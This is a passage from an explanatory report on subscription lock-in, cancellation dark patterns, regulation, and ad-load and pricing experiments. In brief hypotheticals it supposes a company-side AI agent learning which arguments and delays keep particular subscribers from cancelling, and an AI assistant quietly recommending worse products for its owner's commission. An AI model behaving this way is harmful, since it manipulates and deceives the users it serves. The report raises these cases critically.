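| Range across the ten services | 14–230% | 17–259% |
| Share of that extra revenue lost if subscribers must actively renew every six months | 45% | 48% |

On average, inertia roughly doubles what a service earns from the people who sign up, but the effect varies widely between services. The inattention model implies that subscribers to one service stay for 14.2 months but would stay for only 3.9 if they were paying attention. For another service, it implies that they stay for 23.8 months and would otherwise stay for 20.4.

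The data can't show which model is right. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more, and the switching-cost estimates do look too large. For three services, the cost of canceling would have to be at least three times what a typical new subscriber gains from the service. Farrell and Klemperer mention a similar oddity in Shum's study of breakfast cereal, where households acted as if changing brands cost them $3.43, more than the price of any box. Picking a different box takes little effort, so the estimate probably reflects habit.

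The distinction between switching costs and inattention matters for a system that learns from retention. A user held back by a switching cost still leaves once the burden of staying outweighs it. An inattentive user has no working threshold until something makes them look. Suppose a change makes a service no longer worth its price to some subscribers, and each has an 18% chance of noticing in any month. Only 18% of them leave in the first month, but 70% are gone after six. A one-month A/B test would detect about a quarter of the six-month loss. Einav and colleagues found that price increases of a dollar or two at some of the ten services during the study had a negligible effect on cancellations.

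Such a system could also learn to leave inactive subscribers alone, since a friendly email might prompt the same decision as a new card. It could also learn which subscribers' inertia brings in the most revenue. Einav and colleagues separately examined the 1.4% of consumers who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. For this group, the ratio of revenue with inertia to revenue without it was 75% larger on average.

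Requiring people to renew every month would eliminate the extra revenue but annoy those who want the service and are glad not to think about it. If the obstacle is effort, it would also force them to make that effort every month. Requiring renewal every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue with far less bother. Einav and colleagues suggest that digital services could instead require active renewal only when an account has been dormant for some time. Rules against deliberate obstacles to canceling would make it easier to cancel but wouldn't help people who forget to do so.

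All these estimates take the initial subscribers and the prices as given. A company that lost its forgetful subscribers might charge the others more. People may also partly anticipate their own inertia. Einav and colleagues discuss a field experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain at a European newspaper, where fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically. The estimates also don't measure how much of the extra revenue companies give back through cheap trials and low prices, as the two-period model would predict.

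### What ties people to an AI assistant

People who pay for an AI assistant may forget to cancel, as with any subscription. They would also lose what the assistant has stored about them if they left. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) calls this "accumulated context" and compares it to the personalized feeds that made social media hard to abandon. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may leave things out.

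By late 2026, users could take much of this with them. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt that asks their old assistant to list everything it remembers about them, and they paste the answer into Claude. Anthropic describes the feature as experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. The company losing the user also controls the quality of the transfer, because its assistant writes the list.

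Google's Gemini has a similar prompt and also accepts whole chat histories. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users can upload up to five ZIP files a day, each up to 5 GB, and the process may take up to a day. As of April 2026, Google did not offer the feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still promoting imports of chat files and AI-written summaries in November. Meta also accepts chat files, according to Tech and Social Cohesion. *換AI不用重教一次！* (蘇, 2026), a guide from the Taiwanese magazine Business Next, covers moving memory, chats and skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks) between Claude and ChatGPT, with limits that depend on the plan, device and account.

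Switching assistants still takes some patience. When Gemini's import tool launched, Android Authority reported that it had no direct link to other chatbots, so users had to export and upload everything themselves. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says an export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link then expires after 24 hours. People who use an assistant at work have fewer options. OpenAI does not let users export data from Business or Enterprise workspaces through ChatGPT's settings, and Gemini's import tool does not support work or school accounts.

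The Google and Anthropic tools don't transfer connections to other apps, so users have to set those up again. Prompting habits don't reliably transfer either, so a person who has learned to get good spreadsheets out of one assistant may have to learn again with another. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs like this, which a customer incurs once per supplier, from transaction costs, which recur with every switch. Someone who already knows two assistants well can switch between them without relearning either, but the assistants' memories still diverge because each conversation adds context to only one.

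### Useful memory and memory that is only costly to lose

Memory can keep a user from leaving in two ways. An assistant that knows about a user's allergies gives better recipes, which raises v, the worth of the service. An archive of 2,000 old chats that the user never opens but would hate to lose raises only s, the switching cost, because it doesn't improve any answer.

The user in the table is the same as in the first example, with v = 30, u = 18 and s = 5, and memory adds 4 in one way or the other. If the user can freely move useful memory to a rival, the rival could use it just as well, so the outside option, u, also rises by 4.

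| Memory | Exit threshold | Worth of staying, burden at 10 | Worth of staying, burden at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 | 13 |
| Useful, cannot move | 21 | 24 | 13 |
| Useful, moves freely | 17 | 24 | 17 |
| Only costly to lose, cannot move | 21 | 20 | 9 |
| Only costly to lose, moves freely | 17 | 20 | 13 |

Portability brings the threshold back to 17 in both cases. When the memory is useful, portability also lets the user keep its benefit of 4 whatever the provider does. Without it, the provider can raise the burden by 4 and leave the user no better off than before the assistant remembered anything.

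The table probably overstates the lock-in from useful memory, because a new assistant can learn too. If memory is worth 4 a month and a rival needs three months to build up the same knowledge, the user loses at most 12 by switching. Spread over the next two years, that is 0.5 a month, so the threshold would rise by 0.5, not 4. Memory that took years to build, such as the history of a long illness or a half-finished novel, would make people less likely to leave.

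Users can roughly test whether a chatbot's memory improves its answers. ChatGPT offers temporary chats that don't use memory, so a user can ask the same question with and without it. If the answers are equally good, the memory isn't adding much to that task, even if losing it would be unpleasant.

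## What happens when the provider makes leaving difficult?

People who would lose years of saved chats by leaving an assistant face a switching cost, even if nobody designed it. A provider can also create one deliberately, by hiding the cancel button or requiring a phone call. These obstacles are exit friction, which raises the exit threshold without improving the service.

Much exit friction consists of dark patterns, designs that steer users against their own interests or intentions. The simplest is a long cancellation process. The subscriber has to find a link deep in an account menu and click through several pages, each with a prominent button for staying. At each page, some people give up or wrongly think they have finished. If 90% continue past each page, 81% get through two pages but only 53% get through six.

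Companies can add to the pressure by wording the refusal button so that it is embarrassing to click, a practice called "confirmshaming." *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) describes shops whose customers could turn down a discount only by clicking "No thanks, I hate saving money" or something similar. Companies can also make the subscriber refuse a series of offers before continuing, such as a discount, then a free month, then a cheaper plan.

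Some companies let people cancel only by talking to an agent. Mathur and colleagues found that The Sportsman's Guide, an outdoor goods retailer, disclosed only in a PDF of its terms that members had to phone customer service to cancel. A call takes time, and many people find it harder to refuse a person than to click past a page. Calling is especially hard for people who work during the call center's opening hours or dread phone calls.

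### How common are dark patterns?

Mathur and colleagues built a crawler that visited about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 popular English-language shopping sites, added items to the cart and tried to check out. They used software to group the text the crawler collected into about 10,000 clusters, then looked through those for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those crawled. More popular sites were more likely to have them.

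Most of what the researchers found had to do with buying. They counted 632 low-stock messages and 393 countdown timers, and 157 of the timers were deceptive because the offer stayed available after time ran out. They also found 169 cases of confirmshaming, mostly in pop-ups asking for an email address. They found only 31 sites where a service was easy to join but hard to cancel.

That last figure is a poor measure of how common difficult cancellation is. The crawler visited only product, cart and checkout pages and never tried to cancel anything, so it could detect a difficult cancellation process only if the site mentioned it. Most shops also sell things that nobody needs to cancel. The 11% is also a minimum, since the researchers analyzed only text and would have missed many tricks that rely on color or layout.

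Mathur and colleagues also identified 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns. A shop could therefore use a design that had worked elsewhere without running its own tests or knowing why it worked.

### Mild pressure works without much anger

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how much manipulative designs change what people do. They offered participants an identity-theft protection service through a plain design, a mildly manipulative one or an aggressive one. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, the participants believed their own money was at stake, though the researchers never charged anyone and explained the experiment afterward.

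About 11% of people accepted the service with the plain design, 26% with the mild one and 42% with the aggressive one. The mild design more than doubled acceptance, yet the University of Chicago Law School notes that people who saw it were less likely to react angrily than those who saw the aggressive design.

Customers' anger matters to a company mainly if it makes them leave. Suppose that 1,000 existing customers see one of these designs, that each subscription is worth $50 to the company and that each customer's other business is worth $200. At the rates in the experiment, the plain design earns $5,500, the mild one $13,000 and the aggressive one $21,000. The aggressive design earns $8,000 more than the mild one, so it is more profitable unless it drives away at least 40 more customers.

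A system that counts departures would therefore choose mild pressure over stronger pressure only where angry people tend to leave. Either way, it would be unlikely to choose the plain design, because the mild design sells more than twice as many subscriptions and causes little anger. To favor the plain design, the system would need another signal, such as refund requests or a survey asking people whether they had meant to subscribe.

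The experiment tested a single decision about joining a service, and the participants had no history with the seller. Someone who runs into the same trick every month might get angrier or get better at avoiding it. *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, describes skeptics who think motivated consumers will protect themselves without new laws. Luguri and Strahilevitz's results are some evidence against that view, since many participants signed up even though they thought they would have to pay.

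### Amazon Prime and the "Iliad" process

Amazon internally called its process for canceling Prime, its paid membership program, "Iliad," after Homer's epic about a long war. In a 2023 complaint, the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the process. It alleged that Amazon's leaders had slowed or rejected changes that would have simplified the process because those changes reduced the company's profits. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), the FTC also objected to how people joined Prime, including buttons that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping."

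The FTC (2025) alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and knowingly made it difficult to cancel. The judge rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague, and a jury trial began on September 22, 2025. The two sides settled on the trial's fourth day (Goodwin, 2025), so the jury never decided whether the allegations were true. Amazon maintained that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion*).

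Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion in a settlement over Prime memberships, with $1 billion as a civil penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. Two executives paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years. The required changes include a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel that is similar to signing up, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Canceling "must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time consuming" (FOX 13 News, *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges*). Some customers were due automatic refunds of up to $51, and more than 30 million others could be eligible to file claims.

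If the FTC's account is right, people kept the friction in place because they could see what removing it would cost, so no learning algorithm was necessary. Suppose 10,000 people start canceling a $15 monthly subscription each month, and 9,000 of them finish if the process is short but only 7,000 if it is long. An A/B test of the short process would show 2,000 more cancellations and $30,000 less revenue the next month. The result would be the same whether the long process had reminded those 2,000 people why they liked the service or had worn them out.

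A team that judges changes by revenue would reject proposals to shorten the cancellation process, and would keep any accidental complication if fewer people finished canceling. The process could become very long without anyone intending it. A learning system could do the same thing faster, and could show the longest version only to the people most likely to give up.

A test that begins on the cancellation page also misses any sign-ups the company lost because of its reputation for being hard to leave, since it includes only people who have already joined. People may hesitate to join a service they expect to have trouble leaving, just as automatic renewal put some readers off subscribing to the European newspaper.

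Fines also come so late that a learning system can easily fail to account for them. The automatic refunds cover people who joined Prime as far back as June 2019, more than six years before the settlement. During that time, a system that learned from monthly revenue would have reinforced the same practices.

### When is a retention offer an obstacle?

Companies can reasonably object that some of what a cancellation page offers is good for customers. A person leaving because of the price may be glad to hear about a cheaper plan, and someone going away for the summer may prefer pausing to signing up again in the fall.

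In the example from the first section, the user has v = 30, u = 18 and s = 5, so the exit threshold is 17. The burden has just risen to 18, and the user decides to leave. The provider can respond with an offer that cuts the burden by 3 or an obstacle that raises the switching cost by 3.

| Provider's response | Exit threshold | Burden | What the user does | What the user ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
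| None | 17 | 18 | Leaves | 13 |
| Offer | 17 | 15 | Stays | 15 |
| Obstacle | 20 | 18 | Stays | 12 |

An offer that persuades the user to stay leaves them better off than leaving would have, but an obstacle to leaving makes them worse off than if the provider had done nothing.

Cancellation pages often combine offers with obstacles, since even a generous discount is an obstacle if people have to click past five versions of it. A company could separate the two by making the offer after the cancellation takes effect, with a single click to come back. Anyone who returns must want the deal. To measure the difference, the company could randomly assign people to see the same offer before or after cancellation. If 20% stay when the offer comes first and 15% return when it comes afterward, the offer probably accounts for most of the effect. If only 3% return, the company is mostly keeping people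 who gave up or misunderstood the page.

This comparison is imperfect because people who have already left may not read another message. It would help to check later whether those who stayed still use the service. Two months at half price on a $20 monthly subscription saves the customer $20, but one forgotten renewal at full price costs the same amount.

Offers can also be unfair to people who never see them. If a company gives discounts only to customers who start to cancel, those who are loyal, busy or reluctant to make a fuss pay more for the same service. A system that predicts which customers are about to leave could offer each of them a discount just large enough to keep them, without lowering anyone else's price. This would also be exit-margin optimization, even though every discount helps the person who gets it.

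AI agents could make leaving easier or harder. An agent acting for the subscriber could click through six pages as easily as two, which would make long cancellation processes nearly useless for keeping subscribers. Companies might then rely more on phone calls or identity checks that only the account holder can complete. An agent acting for the company could handle cancellation requests, and if the company rewarded it for each subscriber it kept, that would encourage it to learn which arguments, offers and delays work on which subscribers. Cancelling could then become difficult even if nobody at the company designed it to be.

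### Cancellation law in the United States

American regulators classify automatic renewals as a form of negative option billing, which *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines as any sales term that treats a customer's silence as consent to be charged. In October 2024, the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make canceling at least as easy as signing up.

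The rule never took full effect. The FTC had planned to start enforcing it on July 14, 2025, but the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down that month. Industry groups had argued that the FTC had exceeded its authority and acted arbitrarily, but according to MS Law Group, the court based its decision on their procedural objection. The FTC hadn't done the preliminary analysis required for rules with an economic impact above $100 million. The court therefore didn't reject the idea that canceling should be easy.

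The annulment brought back the original 1973 rule. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, that rule covers only "prenotification plans," typically book clubs that announce their next selection and send it unless the member declines. Most digital subscriptions don't work this way.

In March 2026, the FTC restarted its rulemaking by asking for public comments on whether to amend the old rule, what the alternatives might be and which parts of the annulled rule to reconsider, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). Comments were due by April 13. This early step comes before a formal proposal and put no new obligations on companies.

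Companies still have to follow the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a federal law that requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges. The National Law Review's *FTC Seeks Resuscitate Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) notes that federal telemarketing rules and state automatic renewal laws also apply. BCLP's *I'm Not Dead Yet* (2026) notes that the FTC has kept bringing cases under ROSCA. The FTC's case against Amazon relied partly on ROSCA and was settled about two months after the court annulled the click-to-cancel rule. ROSCA can lead to large penalties, but the FTC has to investigate each company separately, often years after the practice began.

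Campbell (2026), in *Mamdani announces new Click-to-Cancel rule for New York City*, reported in July that the city was reviving the federal idea on its own. The rule took effect on October 1, 2026, and requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as they are to sign up for, according to Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026), in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*. Inspectors can check this by comparing the two processes, and a company that lets people join in two clicks will struggle to justify requiring six to leave.

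### Cancellation law in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act already prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. It allows the European Commission to issue guidance on specific practices, including making a service harder to leave than to join. But the ban has large gaps, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. It applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and excludes practices already covered by EU consumer and data protection laws.

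The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on November 11 to close these gaps. Article 10 would extend the ban to every business with an online interface. An annex would list designs that are always illegal, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. The act is meant to replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which already applies to companies outside the EU that target consumers in the EU.

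Under the proposed subscription rules, every online subscription would need a termination button, and people would be able to cancel online in a few clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Companies would have to send renewal reminders, which could help subscribers who have forgotten that they are paying. Before a free trial turns into a paid plan, they would also have to remind customers and get their active agreement (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid*). Customers would keep the right to reach a human, which would help people who get stuck without forcing everyone who wants to leave to speak to an agent.

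Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposed act counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision," the kind of consumer choice that the law on unfair practices protects. A design that keeps people from leaving could therefore break the law even if it never leads them to buy anything new. Article 29 would also ban any conduct that undermines the new rules, including through interface design, so a company probably couldn't add the required button and then hide it. Sibony and colleagues leave open how well the proposal would protect consumers when AI agents are involved.

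Article 10 covers interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers," so a regulator might not have to show that anyone intended to confuse people. This could matter for systems that learn, because a page can become confusing through years of A/B tests without anyone intending it. Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users, which may not fit such a page.

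Companies that break the new rules could be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. But the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on the proposal and may change it. As drafted, it would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

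## How much cost will users bear before they leave?

Cancellation laws limit how a company can keep users from leaving, but it can still measure how much they will put up with before they try. Advertising is convenient for this because a platform can show more ads to a random group of users without announcing it. Economists treat ads on a free service as a price that users pay in attention, and by comparing that group with everyone else, the platform can learn how many people the increase drove away.

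### Twenty-one months of ads on Pandora

From June 2014 to April 2016, the music service Pandora gave different groups of listeners different numbers of ads. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the results for almost 35 million people. Pandora interrupted the music three, four or six times an hour, and each break had one ad, two ads, or alternated between one and two. Each of the nine combinations went to 1% of listeners, while a control group of 10% kept the usual four breaks an hour, with an average of 1.5 ads per break. Listeners stayed in the same group throughout.

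The differences in ad load were smaller than planned, because Pandora changed the ads only in its mobile apps and couldn't always find an advertiser to fill a slot. The group with the lightest load heard 2.7 ads an hour, the control group 3.6 and the group with the heaviest load 5.0.

In the final month, the group with the most ads listened 2.8% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more. Each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. The relationship was close to a straight line, with no sudden drop in listening within the tested range.

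People mostly reacted by opening the app less often or not at all. About 40% of the drop in listening came from people who had stopped using Pandora, and 42% from people who listened on fewer days. Only 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used it. A team that measured only listening time on those days would have missed most of the effect.

With one more ad per hour, about 34 more of every 10,000 listeners had stopped listening by the final month, and 14 more were paying $4.99 a month for the version without ads. Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, while younger listeners were more likely to leave.

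These effects are small compared with ordinary turnover. Only about 41% of the people in the experiment listened to Pandora at all in the final month, and most of the others would have stopped regardless of how many ads they heard. One person's departure is therefore very weak evidence of how many ads that person would have accepted. Pandora could measure the effect of ads only by comparing very large groups.

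### What a short test misses

The effect of ads on listening grew during the experiment, mostly in the first 12 to 15 months. Early on, a 10% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.2%. By the end, the same increase reduced it by about 0.7%. Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners need time to notice a change in the number of ads and then to change their habits.

A company that relied on a one-month test would therefore think its users are about three times as tolerant as they are. Suppose it considers adding 10% more ads. Advertisers pay less per ad when there are more to buy, so revenue would rise by only 0.5% even if nobody listened less. In a one-month test, listening falls by 0.2%, so the company expects a 0.3% gain and adds the ads. A year later, listening has fallen by 0.7%, and the company earns less than before.

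The company may never find out why users are leaving. Once it has given everyone the extra ads, both groups in its next A/B test have them, and people leave both groups at the same rate. These departures don't appear in the test result, which only measures the difference between the groups. A system that adjusts the ad load every month could approve one increase after another this way and end up well past the most profitable load. To see the loss, the company would need a holdout, a random group kept on the old ad load for a long time.

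Pandora couldn't have solved the problem by studying its existing records. Advertisers limit how often one person hears the same ad, so Pandora runs out of ads for people who listen all day. In the records, those people appear to listen more because they hear fewer ads, but they actually hear fewer ads because they listen more. Goli and colleagues tried several standard statistical methods on the control group's records, and all but one of their estimates of the effect on listening time and active days were too large, in one case by a factor of more than five. More ads also appeared to reduce subscriptions in the records, but increased them in the experiment. A system that learned from such records might therefore show too few ads, whereas learning from short experiments might lead it to show too many.

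### A different ad load for each listener

In the summer of 2016, Pandora began another experiment on more than seven million listeners, this time with a wider range of ad loads, from an average of 2.9 ads an hour to 6.7. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025), in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, followed the listeners for 18 months. The table compares the group with the heaviest load with the control group, which heard 4.2 ads an hour.

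| Last week of | Subscribers | Active listeners | Total listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | +14% | −0.5% | −1.4% |
| December 2016 | +18% | −1.1% | −2.5% |
| June 2017 | +16% | −2.3% | −3.8% |
| December 2017 | +19% | −2.4% | −3.6% |

Almost all of the new subscribers had signed up by the end of 2016, but fewer than half of the listeners Pandora would lose had left by then. A six-month test would have shown Pandora nearly all of the gain in subscribers from heavier advertising, but much less of the loss of listeners.

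Goli, Reiley and Zhang then asked what Pandora could gain by giving each person a different ad load. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each listener's response from information collected before the experiment, such as age and listening habits. The total number of ads stayed the same, but the model shifted ads from some listeners to others to increase subscriptions.

They estimated that this would raise profits from subscriptions by 7% without reducing profits from ads. It would also lower listeners' welfare by an estimated 2% on average, with larger losses for people willing to pay more for the service. With a single ad load for everyone, Pandora would have had to show over 22% more ads to sell as many subscriptions.

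The researchers estimated the effects of these personalized ad loads without deploying them. They looked for people whose randomly assigned load happened to match the one the model would have chosen for them, and gave more weight to those from smaller groups so that the matches represented all listeners. This is a sound way to estimate what a policy would have done, but it can't show how people would react if they learned that Pandora was personalizing ad loads, or how advertisers would respond to a different mix of listeners. The welfare figure also depends on assumptions about what people's choices reveal about their preferences.

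The paid version changes which people a company wants to burden. Suppose a free listener brings in $2 a month from ads and might pay $4.99 a month to avoid them. Ten such listeners bring in $20. If heavier advertising makes three of them subscribe and one leave, the ten now bring in about $27, even before counting revenue from the extra ads. All four have reached the exit threshold for the free version, but the company earns more because three of them moved to its paid version. The company may therefore profit from showing more ads to people who especially dislike them, if those people can afford to subscribe.

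Companies may also find it easier to personalize ads than prices. Goli, Reiley and Zhang note in *Personalized Versioning*, an earlier draft of their paper, that Amazon and Staples faced a public backlash for testing different prices on different customers. People seem to mind less when a company personalizes the product itself.

### The theoretical limit of personalization

Goli, Reiley and Zhang also consider a company that knows everything about its listeners. In their simplest model, each person has a maximum ad load and a maximum price they will accept. The company would offer each person only the free version or only the paid one, whichever earned more, and set the ad load or price exactly at that person's limit. As in the earlier example where the provider knew every threshold, everyone worth serving would stay, but none of them would gain from the service.

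Sometimes a company can reach this limit without knowing what each user will accept. Suppose one listener will accept up to ten ads an hour or pay up to $3 a month, while another will accept only four ads but pay up to $8. Each ad per hour earns the company 50 cents a month per listener. If the free version has ten ads an hour and the paid version costs $8 a month, the first listener takes the ads and the second pays, and neither has any surplus left. The company earns the most it could from each of them by offering both the same two choices.

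This doesn't work if one listener is more tolerant of both ads and prices than the other. The company then has to keep at least one version attractive to the less tolerant listener or lose that person's business. Real listeners also differ in more ways than two versions of a service can separate.

With an estimated welfare loss of 2%, Pandora would have been far from taking all of its listeners' surplus. But when Goli, Reiley and Zhang used data from December 2016 to sort listeners into five groups by how strongly the model predicted they would respond to heavy advertising, the groups still differed in the same order a year later. A system may therefore be able to rank users by how much they will bear, and for a long time, even if it can't estimate each person's limit exactly.

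### Why Google showed fewer ads

Measuring users' slow reactions to ads led Google to show fewer of them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied "ads blindness," in which people who often see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. A normal A/B test can't isolate this effect, because a group that sees more ads also has more to click on. The researchers typically ran a test for about three months and then showed both groups the same ads. If one group then clicked less, the difference came from what people had learned during the test.

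This method can measure learning only after the test ends. To track it during the test, Hohnhold and colleagues also showed the new ads to a different random group each day. Each daily group saw the same ads as the long-term group but had almost no experience of them, so any difference in clicking between the two came from learning.

Google used this research when it changed its ad-ranking system in 2011. It also found strong long-term effects on smartphones and cut ad load there by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and the business, though they don't give revenue figures.

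Showing half as many ads can earn more if people pay more attention to each one. Suppose a results page has four ads and people click 1% of the ads they see. A hundred searches then produce 4 clicks. If the page has only two ads and people click 2.2% of them, a hundred searches produce 4.4 clicks.

Ignoring ads takes much less effort than leaving, so people can do it long before they reach their exit thresholds. Advertisers pay for clicks, so ignoring ads also costs Google money, which protects even users who would never have switched to another search engine. But it protects them only from harms that make people click less. Worse search results may cost Google nothing, as the antitrust case suggested.

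Hohnhold and colleagues measured learning across the whole population rather than for each user, so Google couldn't use their results to predict how many ads a particular person would accept. The researchers could predict how people would react to many changes in the number and quality of ads, but found interface changes much harder to model. Dark patterns are interface changes, so a company might have to run a new long-term test for each one.

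### Facebook users who never see ads in their feed

Since 2013, Facebook has shown no newsfeed ads to a random 0.5% of its users. In slides for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis explains that platforms like Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep holdouts to measure the tests' combined effect over time.

*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used this group to measure how much ads reduce Facebook's value to users. In 2022, the researchers asked 53,083 users in 13 countries whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a randomly chosen amount between $5 and $100. Some of those who agreed would actually receive the offer, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median user without ads wanted $31.95 and the median user with ads wanted $31.04, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

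People who were shown ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but they didn't value it noticeably less. They may have left the site to look at what the ads were selling, or the ads may have replaced posts that would have held their attention for longer. A system that measures a service's value by time spent could easily mistake this drop for a loss of value.

The study could reliably detect a difference only if ads lowered the median value by at least $3.18 a month, which was also Facebook's average worldwide revenue per user. It therefore can't rule out that the typical user lost almost as much value from ads as Facebook earned from them. In the United States and Canada, however, Facebook earned $16.10 per user.

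The median is also a poor guide to how people close to leaving felt. If ads had driven some users away, they wouldn't have been there to answer the survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. The median account was more than 11 years old in both groups, and the groups differed by only 11 days. Five of the seven authors worked at Meta during the research, which gave them access to an experiment of this size but is also a reason to want an independent replication.

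Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who worked without Meta, also found that Facebook users react little to the number of ads. Hiding ads had a small effect on a broad measure of engagement after six weeks, and the effect didn't grow over the next 13 weeks. But when the researchers replaced some users' ads with the same number of ads meant for other people, those users spent 13% less time on Facebook in the long run. Irrelevant ads may bother many people more than frequent ones, so the number of ads alone is a poor measure of what users put up with.

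### Personalized prices at ZipRecruiter

Companies can run similar experiments with prices. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) describes one at ZipRecruiter, an online service that helps employers find job candidates. In 2015, ZipRecruiter charged small businesses $99 a month. The researchers randomly showed each of 7,867 potential new customers one of ten prices, from $19 to $399. About a quarter of those offered the usual price signed up. Roughly doubling the price, to $199, reduced sign-ups by only 25%, so ZipRecruiter could have charged far more.

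Dubé and Misra used 12 questions from the sign-up form, including the type of job and the benefits offered, to predict how each business would respond to a price. They estimated that the most profitable single price was $327, which would raise revenue per potential customer by 55%. Personalized prices would raise it by another 19%. The personalized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, although the highest price tested in the experiment was $399. ZipRecruiter's managers didn't want to charge more than $499, and that limit reduced the additional gain to 8%.

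The company then tested the prices on new customers. (Managers chose $249 as the single price because competitors charged similar amounts.)

| Price | Share who signed up | Revenue per potential customer |
|---|---|---|
| $99 for everyone | 23% | $22.57 |
| $249 for everyone | 15% | $37.79 |
| Personalized, up to $499 | 15% | $41.59 |

The model had predicted these results closely. Raising the price for everyone produced a large, clear gain. Personalizing the price added a smaller gain that could have been due to chance (p = 0.069).

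Compared with charging everyone $327, unlimited personalized prices would reduce customers' total surplus by an estimated 25%. With the $499 limit, the loss would be only 2%. More than 60% of customers would pay less than $327, and they tended to be smaller businesses. Those willing to pay the most would lose a great deal. In several of Dubé and Misra's simulations, taking some of the data away from the company left customers with even less surplus, which *The Limits of Price Discrimination* had shown to be possible in theory.

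But using $327 as the baseline favors the company. Every personalized price in the original analysis was above the $99 ZipRecruiter charged before the research began, so all of its customers would have been worse off than they were then. Soon after the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249. Customers lost money from the research mainly because the company learned how much more it could charge all of them.

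These businesses were deciding whether to join, so they had no switching cost yet. Some of them might have accepted a higher price after a year of using the service.

### When does a long horizon protect users?

ZipRecruiter also had to consider how long its customers would stay. Dubé and Misra assumed that existing customers are as likely to renew each month as new ones are to join. The best long-run price then follows the formula that Johari and Schmit found for users whose tolerance changes unpredictably. With a monthly discount factor of 0.996, a company that planned for the long run would charge $261 instead of $327, which is about 20% less but still far more than $99. The effect is modest because few customers stay for long at these prices, and the company has little to gain by keeping them happy.

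Even after 21 months of data, Pandora had little reason to limit ads. The group with the most ads heard 38% more per hour than the control group and listened 2.8% less in the final month, so Pandora could still play each of them about a third more ads. Whether this was profitable depends on what advertisers would pay for the extra ads, which Pandora didn't disclose. A one-month test would have exaggerated the gain, but even a perfect long-term test might have shown that playing more ads was worthwhile for Pandora.

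Nobody knows how far this could go, because Pandora never tested an ad load that drove most people away. If the straight line continued, Pandora could play the most ads in total at about 26 an hour, five times the heaviest load in its first experiment. There is no reason to think the line continues that far. A system that relied on it could pass many listeners' exit thresholds before the problem appeared in the data. ZipRecruiter's $6,292 price has the same problem, since it is more than 15 times the highest price tested.

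Google's long-term measurements led to a much larger change because users' reactions quickly reduced what each ad earned. Long-term planning protects users from a burden only if they eventually respond in a way that costs the company money. To do that, they have to notice the burden, or at least change their behavior because of it, and they need an alternative. If an AI assistant recommends slightly worse products for a year because its owner earns a commission on them, and the user never finds out, even a very patient company will see no reason to stop.

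## Does a user who stays benefit from staying?

A company could reply that a hidden commission is an unusual case, and that people can usually tell whether an app is worth their time and stop opening it if it isn't. This is the strongest defense of judging a system by retention. Nobody has to return to a free app, and there are plenty of others, so someone who opens it every day for a year has chosen it 365 times. Economists call what people show they want through their choices revealed preference. Surveys reach far fewer people than usage data covers, and a company that ignored its users' choices would have to decide for itself what was good for them.

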